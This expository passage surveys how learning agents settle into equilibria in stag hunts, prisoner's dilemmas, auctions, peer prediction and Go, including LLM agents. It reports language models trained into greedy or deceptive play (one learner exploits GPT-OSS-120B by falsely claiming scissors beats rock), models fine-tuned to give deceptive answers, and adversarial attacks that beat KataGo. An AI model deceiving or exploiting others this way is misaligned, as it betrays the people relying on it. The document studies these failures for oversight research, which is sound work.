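Joint stag is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives both players a higher payoff than the other equilibrium, joint hare. Joint hare is risk-dominant, which in a symmetric game with two players and two actions means that hare is the better reply to an opponent who chooses each action with equal probability. Against such an opponent, stag yields 2 points on average and hare yields 3. A player who wrongly expects the other to hunt stag loses 3 points, while one who wrongly expects hare loses 1.

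Gradient learners respond to what each player gains by changing their own action, not to how much better joint stag is than joint hare. If each player receives an extra 10 points whenever the other hunts stag, joint stag gives 14 each and joint hare still gives 3, but the gradients stay the same because no player can affect their own bonus. Seven eighths of starting points still lead to hare. Raising the payoff for joint stag from 4 to 7 instead makes stag a much more likely outcome, because a player gets the increase only by hunting stag. The threshold for q falls from 3/4 to 3/7, and under plain gradient ascent the stag basin grows to about 63% of the square.

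A designer could instead use entropy regularisation to remove the competing equilibria. Strong enough regularisation leaves only one equilibrium, as *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows for a class of games between language-model agents. But that equilibrium may not be the good one. With an entropy bonus of weight 1 in this stag hunt, both players hunt stag only about 6% of the time. Schemes that pay people for agreeing with each other's reports have a similar problem, because giving the same uninformative report is often an equilibrium too.

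### Why independent learners defect

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses payoffs of −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Defecting earns a player one point more in the current round whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round.

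Repeating the prisoner's dilemma adds other equilibria. In the best known, both players use tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. If each round counts for 96% as much as the one before, permanent cooperation against tit-for-tat averages −1 a round and permanent defection averages −1.92, so neither player has a reason to change. Permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

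Cooperation is worthwhile only if the opponent responds strongly enough to the player's moves. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability a after the player cooperates and b after the player defects. The opponent's cooperation always adds 2 points to the player's score, so cooperating loses the player 1 point now and adds an expected 2(a − b) points in the next round. With a discount factor of 0.96, this is worthwhile only if a − b exceeds 0.52. The difference is 1 for tit-for-tat, but 0 for two agents that start out ignoring each other's moves. Both of these agents then learn to defect, without ever encountering an opponent that reciprocates.

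Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of independent learners 50 times, with each agent choosing its move based on the result of the previous round. The pairs averaged −1.98 a round, which means they defected in almost every round.

### Learning that anticipates the opponent's learning

Let θ1 and θ2 be the agents' weights, and V1 and V2 their expected total rewards. An independent learner changes θ1 in the direction that raises V1 while treating θ2 as fixed. LOLA, the method Foerster and colleagues proposed, adds a term to the gradient for the effect of one agent's behaviour on what the other learns.

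1. It predicts the opponent's next gradient step, Δθ2 = η ∂V2/∂θ2, where η is the opponent's step size.
2. It estimates agent 1's reward after that step, which is approximately V1 + Δθ2 · ∂V1/∂θ2.
3. It differentiates this estimate with respect to θ1, taking into account that θ1 affects Δθ2.

If each agent has one weight, the third step adds η · (∂V1/∂θ2) · (∂²V2/∂θ1∂θ2) to the ordinary gradient. The first factor measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's weight. The second measures how much a change in agent 1's weight would alter agent 2's gradient. In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 gains when agent 2 cooperates more, and agent 2 learns to cooperate if agent 1 rewards its cooperation and punishes its defection. The extra term therefore reinforces reciprocity by counting its effect on agent 2's learning, which an independent learner's gradient ignores.

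The same term also stops the circling in matching pennies. For the game f = xy, it changes the row player's update to y + h(x − ηy), which is the extragradient step if η equals h. In repeated matching pennies with exact gradients, LOLA agents learned the equilibrium strategy 98.8% of the time, and independent learners never did.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents with exact gradients earned an average reward of −1.06 a round, and 81% of their play matched tit-for-tat by the researchers' measure, compared with 20.8% for independent learners. When the agents had to estimate gradients from sampled games, the average reward fell to −1.17 and the tit-for-tat figure to 66.4%. An agent also had a selfish reason to adopt LOLA, because against an independent learner it earned −1.28 a round with LOLA and −1.99 with independent learning.

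### What goes wrong with LOLA

LOLA assumes that the opponent learns independently, which is false when both agents use it. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, constructed a game in which this assumption hurts both players. Two riders on a tandem face opposite ways and pedal with forces x and y. Their losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y, so each prefers to pedal forwards but both suffer if they push against each other. Ordinary gradient descent settles where x + y = 1. With a step size of 0.1, LOLA settles where x + y = 4/3, because each rider pushes harder, predicting that the other will give way. Riders who start with equal forces each end with a loss of 0.44 under LOLA, compared with 0 under ordinary gradient descent.

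Their correction, stable opponent shaping, reduces the extra term when it conflicts with a more cautious form of look-ahead, and shrinks it towards zero near a point where the ordinary gradients vanish. They proved that, in any game with sufficiently smooth losses, the method converges to a stable point if it starts close enough to one, and it matched LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma. But this local guarantee doesn't determine which stable point training approaches. *COLA* (2022) tried to remove LOLA's inconsistency by making each agent's prediction match the other agent's actual update, but found that even consistent updates can move players away from stable points.

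LOLA's results also depend on how a strategy is parameterized, a fault similar to the one in the softmax calculation. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) took two networks that behaved the same but had different weights, and a single LOLA update produced very different strategies. They also changed the coordinates of a simple five-weight strategy without removing any of the available strategies. LOLA had reliably found tit-for-tat in the original coordinates but never found it in 20 runs with the new ones. With neural networks, it often ended in unconditional defection.

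Proximal LOLA (POLA) penalises changes in behaviour instead of changes in weights, both for the agent and for its prediction of the opponent. An exact version would give the same result for any two sets of weights that produce the same behaviour, but it is usually intractable to compute. In games where networks could remember the full history, agents trained with an approximation cooperated much more consistently than LOLA agents and still defected against an opponent that always defected. The approximation usually needs many simulated games for each update.

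### Cooperation between similar agents

Agents can also cooperate without repetition. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which each agent first sees a number measuring how different the two agents' policies are.

In the simplest example, players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player submits a threshold and cooperates if the observed difference, which is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, is no higher than that threshold. If both submit a threshold of 1, they always cooperate. A player who lowers their threshold by 0.1 defects 20% of the time, which gains them 0.2 points on average. But this also widens the gap between the thresholds, so the opponent defects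 10% of the time, which loses the player 0.3 points on average.

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but so are constant defection and any other pair of equal thresholds between 0 and 1. The best reply to a threshold in this range is to copy it. If the players take turns responding, both end up at the threshold the first responder faced, so the starting point alone determines how much they cooperate.

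The experiments used a harder version in which a network had to learn a complicated function to cooperate. The payoff was −1 for full cooperation and −5 for full defection. The agents started from random weights and took turns improving against each other, and none of the 26 runs found a cooperative equilibrium. Conditional cooperation improves an agent's payoff only if its opponent already cooperates conditionally, which networks with random weights don't do.

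The researchers then pretrained each network separately to do well against both an exact copy of itself and randomly generated opponents, which taught it to cooperate at low differences and defect at high ones. After pretraining, 26 of 28 runs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. The cooperative equilibria therefore have a basin of attraction, but the agents started almost fully cooperative and lost much of that cooperation once they trained against each other. LOLA could also find such equilibria, though less reliably.

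*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) extends the theory to language models that are told how similar they are. It defines an equilibrium that depends on a similarity score and equals the Nash equilibrium when the score is 0. In two of its games, full cooperation is the only such equilibrium when the score is above 1/2 in one and 2/3 in the other. The result establishes which outcomes are stable, but not that reward training would lead models to reason this way.

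### Language models in social dilemmas

Language models start training with habits learned from human text, which might lead them to a better equilibrium than random networks would reach. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained pairs of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, with an ordinary policy gradient method. The stag hunt paid 4 for joint stag, 0 for stag alone, 3 for hare alone and 1 for joint hare. With these payoffs, stag is the better choice if the other player hunts it more than half the time, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. Plain gradient ascent from uniformly random starting points would reach each equilibrium half the time. Nine of the ten training runs ended with hare.

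Their experiments with chicken show that a model's starting point can depend on arbitrary details. In this game two drivers head towards each other, and each prefers to go straight while the other swerves. When the researchers gave player 1 a running tally of earlier moves, player 1 won its preferred equilibrium in 80% of runs. They then renamed player 2's actions from S and G to N and M, which changed how often the untrained model chose each one. Although the payoffs were identical, the new letters alone moved training into the other basin, and player 2 won every time.

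Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two bargaining games. With independent policy gradients, all of the models became greedy. In the prisoner's dilemma, training removed the cooperation they had started with. In one bargaining game, where players could send messages, the models honestly stated how much the coins were worth to them but still claimed all the coins.

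LOLA takes too much compute for models of this size, so the researchers adapted a related method that needs less, called Advantage Alignment. Its update reinforces moves that help the other agent when the agent being trained has recently done better than expected, and moves that harm the other agent when it has done worse. Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 2.96 a round in the prisoner's dilemma with Advantage Alignment and 1.0 without it. In the bargaining game with messages, agents trained with this method earned 41.6 against each other, while greedy agents earned 27.5 and fully cooperative ones earned nearly 50.

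The researchers also froze trained models and set a new learner to exploit them. The learner exploited GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI running with little reasoning, partly by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved more coins. It learned to cooperate with the agents trained with Advantage Alignment, which is good evidence that these agents are hard to exploit, at least by learners of this kind. But two of eight training runs still ended in greedy equilibria, and all three runs with the same settings on another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down into malformed text. The method also needs access to the other agent's rewards during training, which competing developers might not share.

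In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got cooperation from ordinary reinforcement learning by training agents against a mix of opponents. Small sequence models played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, half the time against another learner and half against a simple fixed strategy drawn at random. The models had no label identifying their opponent, so they learned to infer which kind they faced and adapt during the game. An opponent can pressure an agent that adapts into cooperating on unfair terms. When two learners pressured each other this way, both became more cooperative.

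Agents trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection, and so did agents told who their opponent was. The first result doesn't isolate the effect of varied opponents, because those agents also lacked the pretraining on games between random strategies. The second result supports the proposed mechanism, because those agents still faced varied opponents and differed only in not having to identify them.

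Steering another agent's learning can also produce worse outcomes than independent training. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained one model as a "shaper", which updated its weights only after its opponent had updated several times. In the stag hunt, the shaper led both players to hunt stag in every run. In the prisoner's dilemma, it earned 3.96 points a round while its opponent earned 0.10, although the opponent could have guaranteed at least 1 by always defecting.

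## Auctions and peer prediction, where truth-telling is an equilibrium but may not be learned

Economists who design auctions and surveys choose the payoffs, so they can try to make truth-telling an equilibrium, much as the designers of debate do. Their proofs usually assume that participants reason their way to the equilibrium. Researchers have since replaced the participants with learning algorithms in second-price auctions and peer prediction, and the algorithms often settle on untruthful bids or reports.

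### The bidder who stops learning

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins the item and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth v to you and the highest rival bid is m. If m is below v, bidding v wins and earns you v − m. Any other bid either wins at the same price or loses and earns nothing. If m is above v, bidding v earns nothing, and winning would cost you more than the item is worth. Bidding v is therefore never worse than any other bid, whatever the rivals do, but it is often no better.

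*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies software agents that bid for people, as advertisers' agents do online. Each user reports a value for the item to an agent, and the agents then bid against each other in a long series of auctions. They learn by multiplicative weights, one of the no-regret methods that circle in matching pennies. After each auction, they shift weight towards the bids that would have earned more. An agent cannot bid more than the value its user reported.

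With values of 1 and 0.5, truthful bidding would give a price of 0.5. In the simulation, the high-value agent nearly always won but paid only about 0.27 on average. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that the high-value agent's bids end up spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, while the low-value agent keeps using every bid from 0 to 0.5, choosing higher ones somewhat more often.

Early on, the high-value agent sometimes bids below 0.5 and loses auctions that a higher bid would have won at a profit, so it soon abandons those bids. After that, the low-value agent earns zero whatever it bids, so the relative weights of its bids stop changing long before the truthful bid outweighs the others. The high-value agent stops learning too, because every bid above 0.5 wins at the same price. Neither agent has any regret, and their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but the seller gets about half the revenue that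 truthful bidding would bring.

The low price gives users a reason to lie to their own agents. Suppose a user values the item at 0.4 and the rival agent has a value of 0.5. If the user reports 0.4, the agent almost always loses, but if the user reports 1, it almost always wins and earns the user about 0.13 per auction. The user would lose 0.1 per auction by reporting 1 if the rival agent bid truthfully.

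A losing bidder with nothing at stake is also cheap to bribe. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), the bidder with the highest value offers the others a tiny payment to bid zero. Regret-minimising agents learn to accept, which leaves the seller with no revenue.

First-price auctions, in which winners pay their own bids, have no truthful equilibrium, yet they work better with these agents. A winner has a reason to keep trying lower bids. When those bids fall below the rival's value, the rival can win at a profit again and learns to bid higher. For a broad class of learners, Kolumbus and Nisan proved that if the bids settle into a stable distribution, the price ends up close to the second-highest value, and users gain nothing by misreporting to their agents. *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (2026) proves convergence without that assumption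 for learners that meet a stricter standard, namely that in hindsight they could not have gained by replacing every use of one bid with another.

One way to repair the second-price auction is to make all agents bid at random for a long initial period, so that the truthful bid builds up a lead before the signal fades. Another, from *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024), is to mix in a second kind of truthful auction. For example, the seller could occasionally pick one bidder, draw a price at random between 0 and 1, and sell at that price if the bid is at least as high. If that bidder values the item at v, a bid of b earns vb − b²/2 on average, which has a slope of v − b. If v is 0.5, the slope is 0.3 at a bid of 0.2 and 0.01 at a bid of 0.49. The losing bidder now has a gradient towards bidding v, but it weakens as the bid approaches v. If the seller does this in only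 1% of auctions, the gradient is also a hundred times weaker.

### Paying raters to agree

Peer prediction is a way to pay for honest reports that nobody can check, such as essay grades or labels for training data. It rewards each person according to how their report relates to a peer's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) summarises the original result, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005. If everyone shares the same prior beliefs, truthful reporting can be a strict equilibrium even though nobody observes the truth. However, people can earn at least as much in equilibria where their reports carry no information.

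Suppose two raters each judge whether an item is good or bad. Half the items are good, and each rater's private impression is correct 80% of the time, independently of the other's. The simplest scheme, output agreement, gives each rater 1 point if their reports match. Two truthful raters match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If one rater is truthful, the other earns 0.68 points on average by reporting their impression and 0.32 by reporting the opposite, so truth-telling is an equilibrium. But it is also an equilibrium for both raters to always say "good", and this earns each of them 1 point per item instead of 0.68 because their reports always match.

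Like the stag hunt, this game has two competing equilibria. But the one the designer wants, truth-telling, pays less than the other, whereas in the stag hunt the equilibrium an overseer would want, joint stag, paid more. If your peer is truthful with probability q and otherwise says "good", truthful reporting earns you 0.5 + 0.18q and always saying "good" earns 1 − 0.5q, so truthfulness is better only if q exceeds about 0.74. When raters choose between these two strategies, plain gradient ascent leads to truth-telling from only about 14% of starting points.

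Correlated agreement, which Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced in 2013, removes the advantage of always saying "good". It gives a rater 1 point if their report matches a peer's report on the same item, and subtracts 1 point if it matches the peer's report on a different item. Raters who always say "good" match on both and score zero, while truthful raters match on different items only half the time.

| The two raters | Output agreement | Correlated agreement |
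|---|---|---|
| Both truthful | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Both always say "good" | 1 | 0 |
| Both report the opposite of their impression | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| One truthful, one reporting the opposite | 0.32 | −0.18 |

*Measuring Performance of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, by Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, compares schemes in a model where better-paid strategies spread through a population. The measure is the size of the truthful equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of starting populations that converge to truth-telling. Schemes that compare reports across several items, such as correlated agreement, were more robust than output agreement.

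### Which learners become truthful

In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) proved one negative and one positive result about pairs of learning raters. Each rater can report truthfully, report the opposite, always say "good" or always say "bad".

The negative result is that, for every payment scheme that looks back over a fixed number of items, some pair of no-regret learners fails to become truthful. The proof constructs a sequence of reports that do not depend on the raters' impressions but leave neither rater with regret.

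The positive result concerns correlated agreement and learners that choose among the options according to what each would have earned so far, such as multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate. The running total for always saying "good" rises by 1 when the peer switches to "good" and falls by 1 when the peer switches back, so it stays between −1 and 1. Constant reports can therefore never build up a lead. The totals for truthful and opposite reporting always sum to zero, so at least one is not negative, and the learner picks that option at least a quarter of the time. If one rater favours the truth and the other its opposite, both lose points on average until one changes. Once the same option has a large lead for both raters, each rater's choices increase that option's lead for the other.

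The raters therefore end up either both reporting truthfully or both reporting the opposite. The payments cannot distinguish these two outcomes, so the designer needs outside information, such as which answer is more common. A correction to the theorem added the condition that the chance of trying other options must shrink fast enough as the lead grows. Without this condition, the probability that the raters choose the shared option still approaches 1, but they might never stop departing from it occasionally. The theorem also assumes that there are two possible impressions, that the raters' impressions are positively correlated, and that the raters see a stream of statistically similar items. The accompanying simulations do not properly test the theorem, because the code drew impressions that violate the correlation assumption and counted agreement on an uninformative report as convergence.

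### Weak incentives give weak gradients

Correlated agreement makes the uninformative equilibrium unprofitable but does not eliminate it. If your peer always says "good", every report earns you zero on average. Similarly, a prover gains nothing by changing its messages if its verifier has learned to ignore them. If your peer is truthful with probability q, being truthful earns you only 0.18q more than a constant report.

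Suppose a single weight sets your own probability p of being truthful, through the softmax formula from the stag hunt. The gradient is 0.18qp(1 − p). It is 0.0225 when p and q are both one half, but about 0.00002, more than a thousand times smaller, when both are 1%. The learners in the positive theorem avoid this problem because they start with no preference among the options and constant reports never gain a lead. Neither condition holds for a neural network that already gives the same answer to everything.

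The incentive also depends on how much the raters know. If each is correct with probability a, truthful raters earn (2a − 1)²/2 per item under correlated agreement. This is 0.18 when a is 80% but only 0.005 when a is 55%. Individual payments are −1, 0 or 1, so the noise is much larger than the incentive. The average payment exceeds its standard error after about 14 items when a is 80%, but only after about 20,000 when a is 55%. Overseers are likely to need the most help on hard questions, where this incentive is weakest.

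Real graders face the same difficulty. *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment* (Shnayder and Parkes, 2016) simulated several schemes on three million peer assessments from edX, an online course platform. Under all of them, graders gained relatively little from effort because peers often disagreed.

Truthful reporting can be an equilibrium that no learner would stay at. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies raters who form an impression on a continuous scale but can report only "high" or "low". In its example, each impression is the sum of a shared quality and the rater's own noise, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the designer asks raters to report "high" above some threshold. Under output agreement, which pays raters when their reports match, a threshold of 0 is an equilibrium. But if the threshold is 0.1, a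 rater with an impression of 0.11 sees slightly less than a 50% chance that the peer's impression is above 0.1, and so does better to report "low". When such raters switch, the effective threshold rises, and the raters just above the new threshold have the same reason to switch. Eventually everyone always reports "low". If the threshold starts slightly below 0, everyone ends up always reporting "high".

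Penalising agreement across different items can make an informative threshold stable. But often there is only one such threshold, and it depends on how the impressions are distributed, not on what the designer asked for. If a teacher announces a high standard, graders could still drift to another one. Frongillo and colleagues found that asking for "low", "medium" or "high" and then converting the answers to two grades gives the designer more stable thresholds to choose from.

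### Language models that score one another

A language model can play the output-agreement game with itself. In majority-vote training, it answers a question many times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that gradient ascent on this reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

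A model trained on many questions can also learn the equivalent of always saying "good". In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, using majority vote as the reward. The model improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged towards a single output. A smaller Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining improved under the same reward, as did a Llama model after further pretraining on mathematics and fine-tuning on worked reasoning. The difference therefore came from the starting weights.

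*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks for an explanation in whole batches of questions, examining whether the errors in the votes share a component. Errors that push the weights in unrelated directions can partly cancel out, but a shared error accumulates.

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a reward that gives nothing for constant reports. Three models with about 7 billion parameters each judged whether another model's answers were correct. For each pair of judges, the researchers counted the four combinations of verdicts in a two-by-two table and calculated its determinant, which is zero if either judge always gives the same verdict. The reward multiplies the determinants from two separate sets of questions. The researchers adjusted the judges' verdict probabilities over ten rounds without changing the networks'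 weights. The majority verdict reached 70.7% accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options each, it reached 22.5%, up from 18.1% but still below the 25% expected from random guessing.

Chen and colleagues also proved that the judges' last iterates converge to a truthful equilibrium, but the proof assumes that the judges' policies stay close to a truthful starting point. All the judges always saying "correct" is also an equilibrium, because no single judge could then make any determinant differ from zero, but the proof excludes it by assumption.

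In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) trained a model's weights using a score for each answer. The score was how much the answer raised the log-probability that a small "expert" model gave to other models' answers. In theory, honest answers form an equilibrium of this game, and no other equilibrium gives a higher score. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer the higher-scoring one. This restored most of the accuracy lost in the deceptive fine-tuning, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on a 7-billion-parameter model's direct judgments worked less well.

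The answers came from four copies of Llama, only one of which was told to deceive. The researchers collected the pairs before training, so the participants could not adapt to one another. The result is good evidence that training on the scores can teach honesty when most participants are already honest, but it does not test whether a population of learners would become honest.

In a separate test with Mistral-7B as the expert, deceptive answers outscored honest ones once at least half of the four participants were deceptive. A smaller expert, with 360 million parameters, did better, and a participant generally gained by switching to honesty even with three deceivers out of four. But the training pairs compare answers from different participants rather than one participant's honest and deceptive answers, and the results for comparisons between participants were mixed when there were three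 deceivers.

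## Self-play in search of an unbeatable strategy, in Go, Stratego and attacker–defender training

A losing bidder in a second-price auction stops learning because none of its bids earns anything. Similarly, programs that learn by playing against themselves learn little about situations that rarely come up in their own games. In the board game Go, for example, an optimal strategy provably exists and the best programs play far better than people, yet researchers have trained weak programs that beat the best ones nearly every time.

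In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines, and capture stones by surrounding them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Both players see the whole board. Dean (2026) notes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the rules are deterministic and the only reward is the win or loss at the end. Most rule sets forbid repeating an earlier board position, so no game can go on forever. White usually gets a fractional number of points for moving second, which rules out ties.

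These facts are enough to prove that perfect play exists. Start from finished games, where the winner is known, and work backwards. A player about to move is winning if at least one move leaves the opponent losing, and is losing if no move does. Repeating this step eventually labels every position, including the empty board, so one colour can force a win. (A position here includes the history of the game, which determines the repetitions that the rules forbid.)

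A player who follows these labels never loses from a winning position, however strange the opponent's moves. The player also never needs to randomise, so the theorems showing that learners circle in matching pennies don't apply. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), and no computer could label them all.

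### How self-play trains a Go program

AlphaGo, built by the company DeepMind, beat the top professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. Its successor AlphaZero learned without any human games. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe its training loop in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*:

1. A neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
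2. Before each move, a Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to explore promising continuations. It usually finds a better move than the network alone would choose.
3. The program plays whole games against itself this way and stores them.
4. Gradient descent brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results. The updated network plays the next games.

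KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, trains this way with some refinements. Since November 2020, volunteers' computers have played more than 106 million training games for its main run, according to KataGo's training site.

If the network could store a separate entry for every position, and the games kept visiting all of them, this loop would in effect work out the labels in the proof. A real network is trained on only a tiny fraction of positions and has to generalise to the rest. Self-play might still make a program hard to exploit, because its opponent is always as strong as it is and always searching for a way to win. Wang and colleagues add that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium.

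### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested that hope by freezing KataGo and training an adversary to beat it. The adversary started from random weights and could only make legal moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position but not read the weights. It used the same kind of training loop as KataGo, except that it learned only from its own moves and its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A beginner would lose every game against a superhuman opponent and learn little, so the adversary first faced early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

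The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget. It won by getting KataGo to end games too early, when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. After a simple patch stopped this, the adversary lost all of its 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and found a more serious attack. The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones that KataGo wrongly treats as safe, then captures the ring. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The table gives its results against the unpatched program. A visit is roughly one step in which the tree search examines a position, and the adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

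| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. More search reduces the weakness, but few users could run ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. In games it loses, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

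The adversary is nonetheless a poor Go player. It beats KataGo, and KataGo beats human amateurs, but amateurs beat the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that such loops become rare among highly skilled players of games like Go. If that were so, a program's strength against other strong players would be a fair guide to how well it does against its worst-case opponent.

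One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Beating KataGo with ordinary play is far harder. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's strongest professional, became the first player to beat it in an official game, and he needed a two-stone head start, as 천 (2026) reports in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*.

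The adversary's win rates also put a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If the two sides take each colour equally often, a perfect player wins at least half its games against anyone, because one of the colours can always force a win. The adversary won 97.3% of its games, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50, even though it played better than any human.

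### Why self-play left the weakness in place

Let d(s) be the probability that a self-play game passes through position s. The average gradient is a sum over all positions, with the correction for each position weighted by d(s). If d(s) is zero, the network can be completely wrong about s without affecting the gradient. Its output for s then depends on what it learned from other positions.

To be unbeatable, KataGo must play well in every position an opponent could steer it into. It can ignore positions that only its own bad moves would lead to. Self-play mostly visits a much smaller set, the positions reached when both sides play moves the program rates highly.

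Self-play can also fail to correct a mistake that both copies share. If the network rates a ring of stones as safe, the copy playing the other colour has no reason to surround it, so the ring is seldom captured and training seldom includes a result that would correct the mistake. Tree search helps only to a limited extent because it uses the same network to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, think something like this is the likely cause. They suggest that facing a single opponent with identical reasoning discourages exploration and leaves the program in a local equilibrium.

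A patch to KataGo provided some evidence for this explanation. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, and by May 2023 the adversary lost all 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits per move. The network could evidently learn the missing judgments once its games included these positions.

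Missing positions are only part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the patched networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slight variation of the same attack. KataGo had learned to handle the rings it trained on without learning the general rule, which people can easily teach to a novice.

Another weakness, which Tseng and colleagues call the "gift attack", probably has a similar origin. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and the rule against repeated positions then stops it from recapturing. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, the research institute FAR.AI's summary of the work, points out that this rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. Similar shapes come up fairly often in normal games, where they are harmless. The commenter inspected the network's raw outputs and found no sign that it had learned when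 the rule matters.

### Three defences, and new adversaries against each

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to remove the weakness, each time training new adversaries against the defended program.

The first defence was the KataGo developers' own patch, which by then had been trained for longer and on more attack positions. The second was a nine-round arms race, starting from the original KataGo. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the frozen adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

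The third defence was a new Go program, trained from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether stones are safe that fails on large rings. The researchers estimate that the new program plays at the level of top professionals when given 32,768 visits per move.

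| Defended program | Type of attack | Defender's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Patched KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Patched KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
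| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence failed against some new adversary, usually one that used another variant of the ring attack. A person would find these variants similar and equally easy to answer. The transformer also failed, so convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness, though a much deeper transformer might still do better. The transformer tested also lost 2.5% of games, at 512 visits, to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo.

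Both KataGo and its adversaries improved over the nine rounds instead of cycling as players do in matching pennies, but the adversaries still found new attacks. Each new version of KataGo could generally beat all the earlier adversaries, given at least 16 visits per move, and the adversaries could beat earlier versions of KataGo. KataGo's training data still included games from every previous round, which probably kept it from forgetting how to beat earlier adversaries.

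An adversary's win rate also depends on the effort put into the attack, so a low rate can understate a network's weakness. *Beyond the Board* reports that one ring adversary won only 27% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. A later adversary won 56% at the same setting against the May 2024 network, even though that network had trained on more attack positions, including some from the earlier adversary.

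The defences did increase the computing needed for an attack. In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defender, and defending against any one known attack took little. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, if researchers find faster ways to generate them. But an attacker has to find only one gap, and the ninth-round adversary needed 26% of the computing that went into the defender, while the separately trained one needed less than 5%.

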